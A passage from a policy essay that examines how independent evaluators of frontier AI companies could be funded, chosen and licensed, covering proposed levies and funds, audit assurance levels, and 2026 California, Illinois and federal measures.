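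American law offers precedents for a compulsory levy. Listed companies must pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit them, but each company still hires its own auditor. Drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and the agency spends them on reviewing trials that the companies ran. These precedents show that governments can make an industry pay for its own oversight, but not whether a pooled fund would choose private evaluators well. The best evidence on that question is still the pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat, which changed several rules at once.

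None of the five arrangements gives an evaluator the right to enter a company. METR doesn't need OpenAI's money, but it can work at OpenAI only by invitation. A fund could assign METR to a company that then showed it nothing useful, so a law on how evaluators are paid would also need a rule on access.

### What a levy would raise

Suppose a law imposed a levy of 0.05% on an AI company with $100 billion in revenue. The levy would yield

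0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million a year.

METR's new commitments come to about $24 million a year if it spreads them over three years, and Redwood Research spent $2.9 million in 2024. One such company could fund both organisations, with about $23 million left for others, by contributing five cents of every $100 in sales.

Koivula and Tlaie proposed the same percentage in 2025, but applied it to each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI. The leading companies were then spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what large American companies pay their auditors. A company that rents its computers would pay little under this scheme because it has little capital spending of its own. A levy on revenue would collect little from a young company, which may train a dangerous model before it earns much. A levy on the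 computing used in training would avoid both problems, but companies are especially secretive about that figure.

If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year including overheads, Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, with six people for four months, would cost about $1 million, excluding computing. The levy's $50 million would pay for 50 assessments of that size or 100 full-time evaluators, more than twice METR's staff. If several companies paid, the fund would probably have more money than it could spend on qualified evaluators.

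### Who would run the fund

Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, to start the fund and an independent non-profit to run it. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, who would have to stop assessing a company after a set period and would have a protected channel for reporting interference. The model is TÜV, the German system of safety inspection, which began after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The comparison is encouraging, but AI companies have less reason to keep a voluntary fund going than brewers had to get their boilers inspected, because much of the harm from a misused AI model would fall on strangers.

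Kalkar and colleagues propose making payment compulsory. In their scheme, an oversight body decides which independent verification organisations (IVOs) qualify, and a separately governed administrator collects the fees and assigns the work. An evaluator bids by submitting a plan that states its question, the version of the system it will test, its methods and the evidence it needs. A committee whose members serve fixed terms compares prices only among bids that are technically good enough. The company can object that an evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks expertise, but it can't choose its evaluator.

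The administrator pays the evaluator as it completes agreed stages, and never pays more for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Paying for each fault would give the evaluator a reason to exaggerate. Some of the money goes into a reserve for repeating assessments and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto its use.

Two other rules address problems that evaluators met at AI companies in 2026. The first would have an arbitrator with binding powers settle disputes over access, whereas Transluce has to take its disputes with OpenAI to the company's own executives and its foundation's committee. The second would let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding records. A further rule would stop IVOs from selling advice to the companies they assess. It would have covered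 Arthur Andersen's work for Enron, but it might not cover Accenture, whose known conflict is that it helps Anthropic sell to other businesses.

The scheme needs an oversight body, a fund administrator, certifiers and institutions that check whether test methods work. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of these do not yet exist or do not yet have the mandate. Kalkar and Chowdhury work at Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that could bid for the work.

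### How much an audit can prove

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how far a particular audit can be trusted. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The first level matches best practice in January 2026, when the proposal was published. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for all leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet perform an audit at the third or fourth level.

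The levels would help the hospital in the earlier example, which couldn't tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one. But they measure how much an auditor could see and how much it took on trust, and an auditor with excellent access can still be too lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also propose that audit findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for example after a company changes its model.

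According to NPR, several evaluators have also adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard of "minimum operating conditions" that includes questions about how an evaluation was run and about conflicts of interest. SecureBio followed the standard when it disclosed that OpenAI had given it four business days with Astra. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

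AEF-1 makes poor arrangements visible, but it did not get SecureBio more time. An evaluator that insisted on the 20 business days the standard suggests would risk losing the work to another that accepted four. The standard would put more pressure on companies if evaluators agreed to refuse work that fell far short of it, though a refusal would leave the public without an outside test.

### California licenses evaluators

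California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates an official status for independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria, which must take account of an applicant's expertise, its conflicts of interest and its freedom from the assessed company's control. An IVO may accept payment from the company at market rates if the amount doesn't depend on the result. This payment rule is roughly the one that Apollo and OpenAI already followed, and the company still chooses its evaluator.

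SB 813 explicitly does not require developers to hire an IVO, but it gives them an incentive to do so. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company had an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) calls the meaning unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in a company's favour. If courts gave audits much weight, companies would buy them without a mandate and would have a reason to choose the easiest one that counted.

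The second law, AB 1405, makes it illegal from 1 January 2029 to sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering. A covered audit checks the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so a scientific study of whether a model deceives its users would probably not count. According to Mondaq, auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months.

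The rule on auditors' future jobs became weaker before the bill passed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit, so an auditor can apply once the audit is over.

On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to move faster. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027. The order also asked for expert recommendations on stronger measures by 16 November 2026. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* says these measures included requiring the leading companies to host an IVO in their laboratories,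 and to have IVOs check their safety filings and verify a "kill switch" for their most capable models. Each measure would create steady work for evaluators but would need a change in the law.

### Laws and promises that create demand

Illinois has the clearest mandate for AI companies. SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large developers to undergo a yearly audit of how they handle catastrophic risks, starting in 2028. NPR's report that autumn that no law required outside evaluation was true only in the sense that the Illinois requirement had not yet taken effect.

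According to Kalkar and colleagues, SB 315 requires auditors to be competent and "financially independent" of the companies, but doesn't specify who approves them. The independence requirement could be hard to apply. If accepting a company's fee makes an auditor dependent, somebody else has to pay. If an ordinary fee is acceptable, Illinois will have made the arrangement in the first row of the payment table compulsory.

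In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would go further. It would require assessments of very large developers every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. It was still a proposal in October. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a separate discussion draft from June, also provides for assessments twice a year. It would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct and override some state AI laws, possibly including the Illinois mandate.

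NPR says that the EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it. Koivula and Tlaie say that the code of practice under the Act requires independent assessment in certain cases. Companies choose whether to sign the code, and those that sign accept its terms. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, which has no legal force, on 29 September 2026. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its November pilots, so evaluators got work through a voluntary promise more than a year before the Illinois mandate takes effect.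 The companies still decided whom to invite and on what terms.

| Measure | Status | Effect on evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by 1 May 2027 | Licenses them; companies can use them or not |
| California AB 1405 | Law; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Licenses them |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026; pilot scheme | Approves up to five; verified companies get some help in civil cases |
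| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Creates demand |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | Creates demand among signatories |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress | Would create demand and license them |
| White House Accord | Voluntary promise | Creates some demand, on the companies' terms |

California has also created demand for independent audits outside catastrophic risk. SB 1119, signed on 10 September, requires independent child-safety audits of companies that operate companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

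### Are there enough evaluators?

A mandate could easily require more qualified evaluators than there are, and even good evaluators are unsure what their results prove. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure that a test's results mean much outside the setting in which it took place. Untrained firms might just fill in checklists. California also lets licensed accountants meet some of its independence and reporting rules through their existing licence. This will bring in firms that understand internal controls, though presumably few of them can detect hidden aims in a model.

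BSA, a trade group for software companies, argued for similar reasons that a state framework for IVOs was premature. Supporters of a mandate can reply that few people will train as AI auditors until someone has to hire them. Kalkar and colleagues would license evaluators only for particular kinds of work, so that an expert on classroom tutoring systems couldn't assess hacking. They would also include test cases in evaluators' ordinary work without telling them, an idea from forensic laboratories. Both ideas are sensible, but Illinois's mandate starts in 2028 and nobody yet certifies AI evaluators. The first audits will probably be modest, and an accurate label such as Brundage and colleagues' first level would do less harm than a certificate that implied a more thorough audit.

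New evaluators could also end up thinking much like the existing ones. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, who warn that evaluators and company staff share social circles and ideas about which risks matter. Training more people in the same few places would ease the shortage but would not bring in a wider range of ideas.

### Would mandatory access leak secrets?

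Mandatory assessment would put more outsiders inside companies that already worry about leaks. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and people they hire to test their network security. They suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site, or using AI to summarise what auditors can't see directly. Kalkar and colleagues propose security checks on evaluators, restrictions on copying, and revoking the licence of anyone who mishandles secrets.

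These measures protect documents better than ideas. An accountant who remembers a company's sales figures can do limited damage with them a year later, but an evaluator who remembers how a company trained its best model could help a competitor a great deal. Koivula and Tlaie's rule that assessors must move to another company after a set period makes this worse, because the same few people would learn the secrets of one rival after another. With so few assessors, a government would struggle to both keep them impartial by rotating them and protect secrets by restricting them to one company.

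Protecting secrets could also leave the public with less information than it gets now. In Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, the company and the oversight body receive the full report. The public gets a structured statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations, together with anonymous findings from many assessments. Even with redactions, METR's published reports on Anthropic probably contain more argument than such a statement would. The loss might be worthwhile if a regulator could read the full report and act on it, but neither of California's new laws gives the state that role.

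### Rules written by the companies

Large AI companies have helped shape these rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported California's two laws, according to KultureGeek's *Californie : deux nouvelles lois sur l'IA renforcent les audits et la sécurité*. SB 813 requires the agency's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, alongside safety experts. Amendments in August removed a proposed state AI commission and state-written minimum safety standards, a change BSA welcomed. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) says that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California, which gives the state unusual power over the industry and a strong reason not to drive it away.

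The content of a law is better evidence of its quality than whether companies support it. There is some reason to suspect that SB 813 favors companies, since it imposes no requirements on developers and may help them in court. Still, writing sensible rules on access requires advice from people who know how companies train models. Kalkar and colleagues would let companies give technical advice on assignments but not vote on them.

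Critics of regulation often say that large firms welcome it because small rivals can't afford it. This criticism fits the rules for evaluators better than it fits the Illinois law and the FRONTIER AI Act, which both apply only to large developers. Registered auditors in California must write standard operating procedures, keep all their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years and pay an annual fee. These costs might burden a five-person non-profit, but they would be negligible for a firm as large as Accenture.

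### Catastrophic risk and ordinary harm

The Illinois law and both federal proposals address catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues object that this leaves out common harms, such as an unfair system for screening job applicants. They cite a draft bill that Anthropic has offered to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

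If evaluators are scarce, there is a case for starting with catastrophic risks, where the harm would be greatest and buyers are least able to check a model for themselves. But this reasoning doesn't cover people harmed by a system that somebody else bought, such as job applicants, who neither chose the system nor can test it. Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm among the risks that an auditor should examine, so focusing on the most capable models doesn't have to exclude everyday harm.

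Kalkar and colleagues' alternative would make the shortage of evaluators worse. They want products assessed where people use them, so the same model might need an assessment for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails. In a survey they cite, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Even if only one use in a thousand were risky enough to need an IVO, a few dozen IVOs could hardly assess them all. California's child-safety audits are a more manageable model, because they cover one kind of product and one group of people, and they need specialists in children's welfare more than the researchers AI companies compete to hire.
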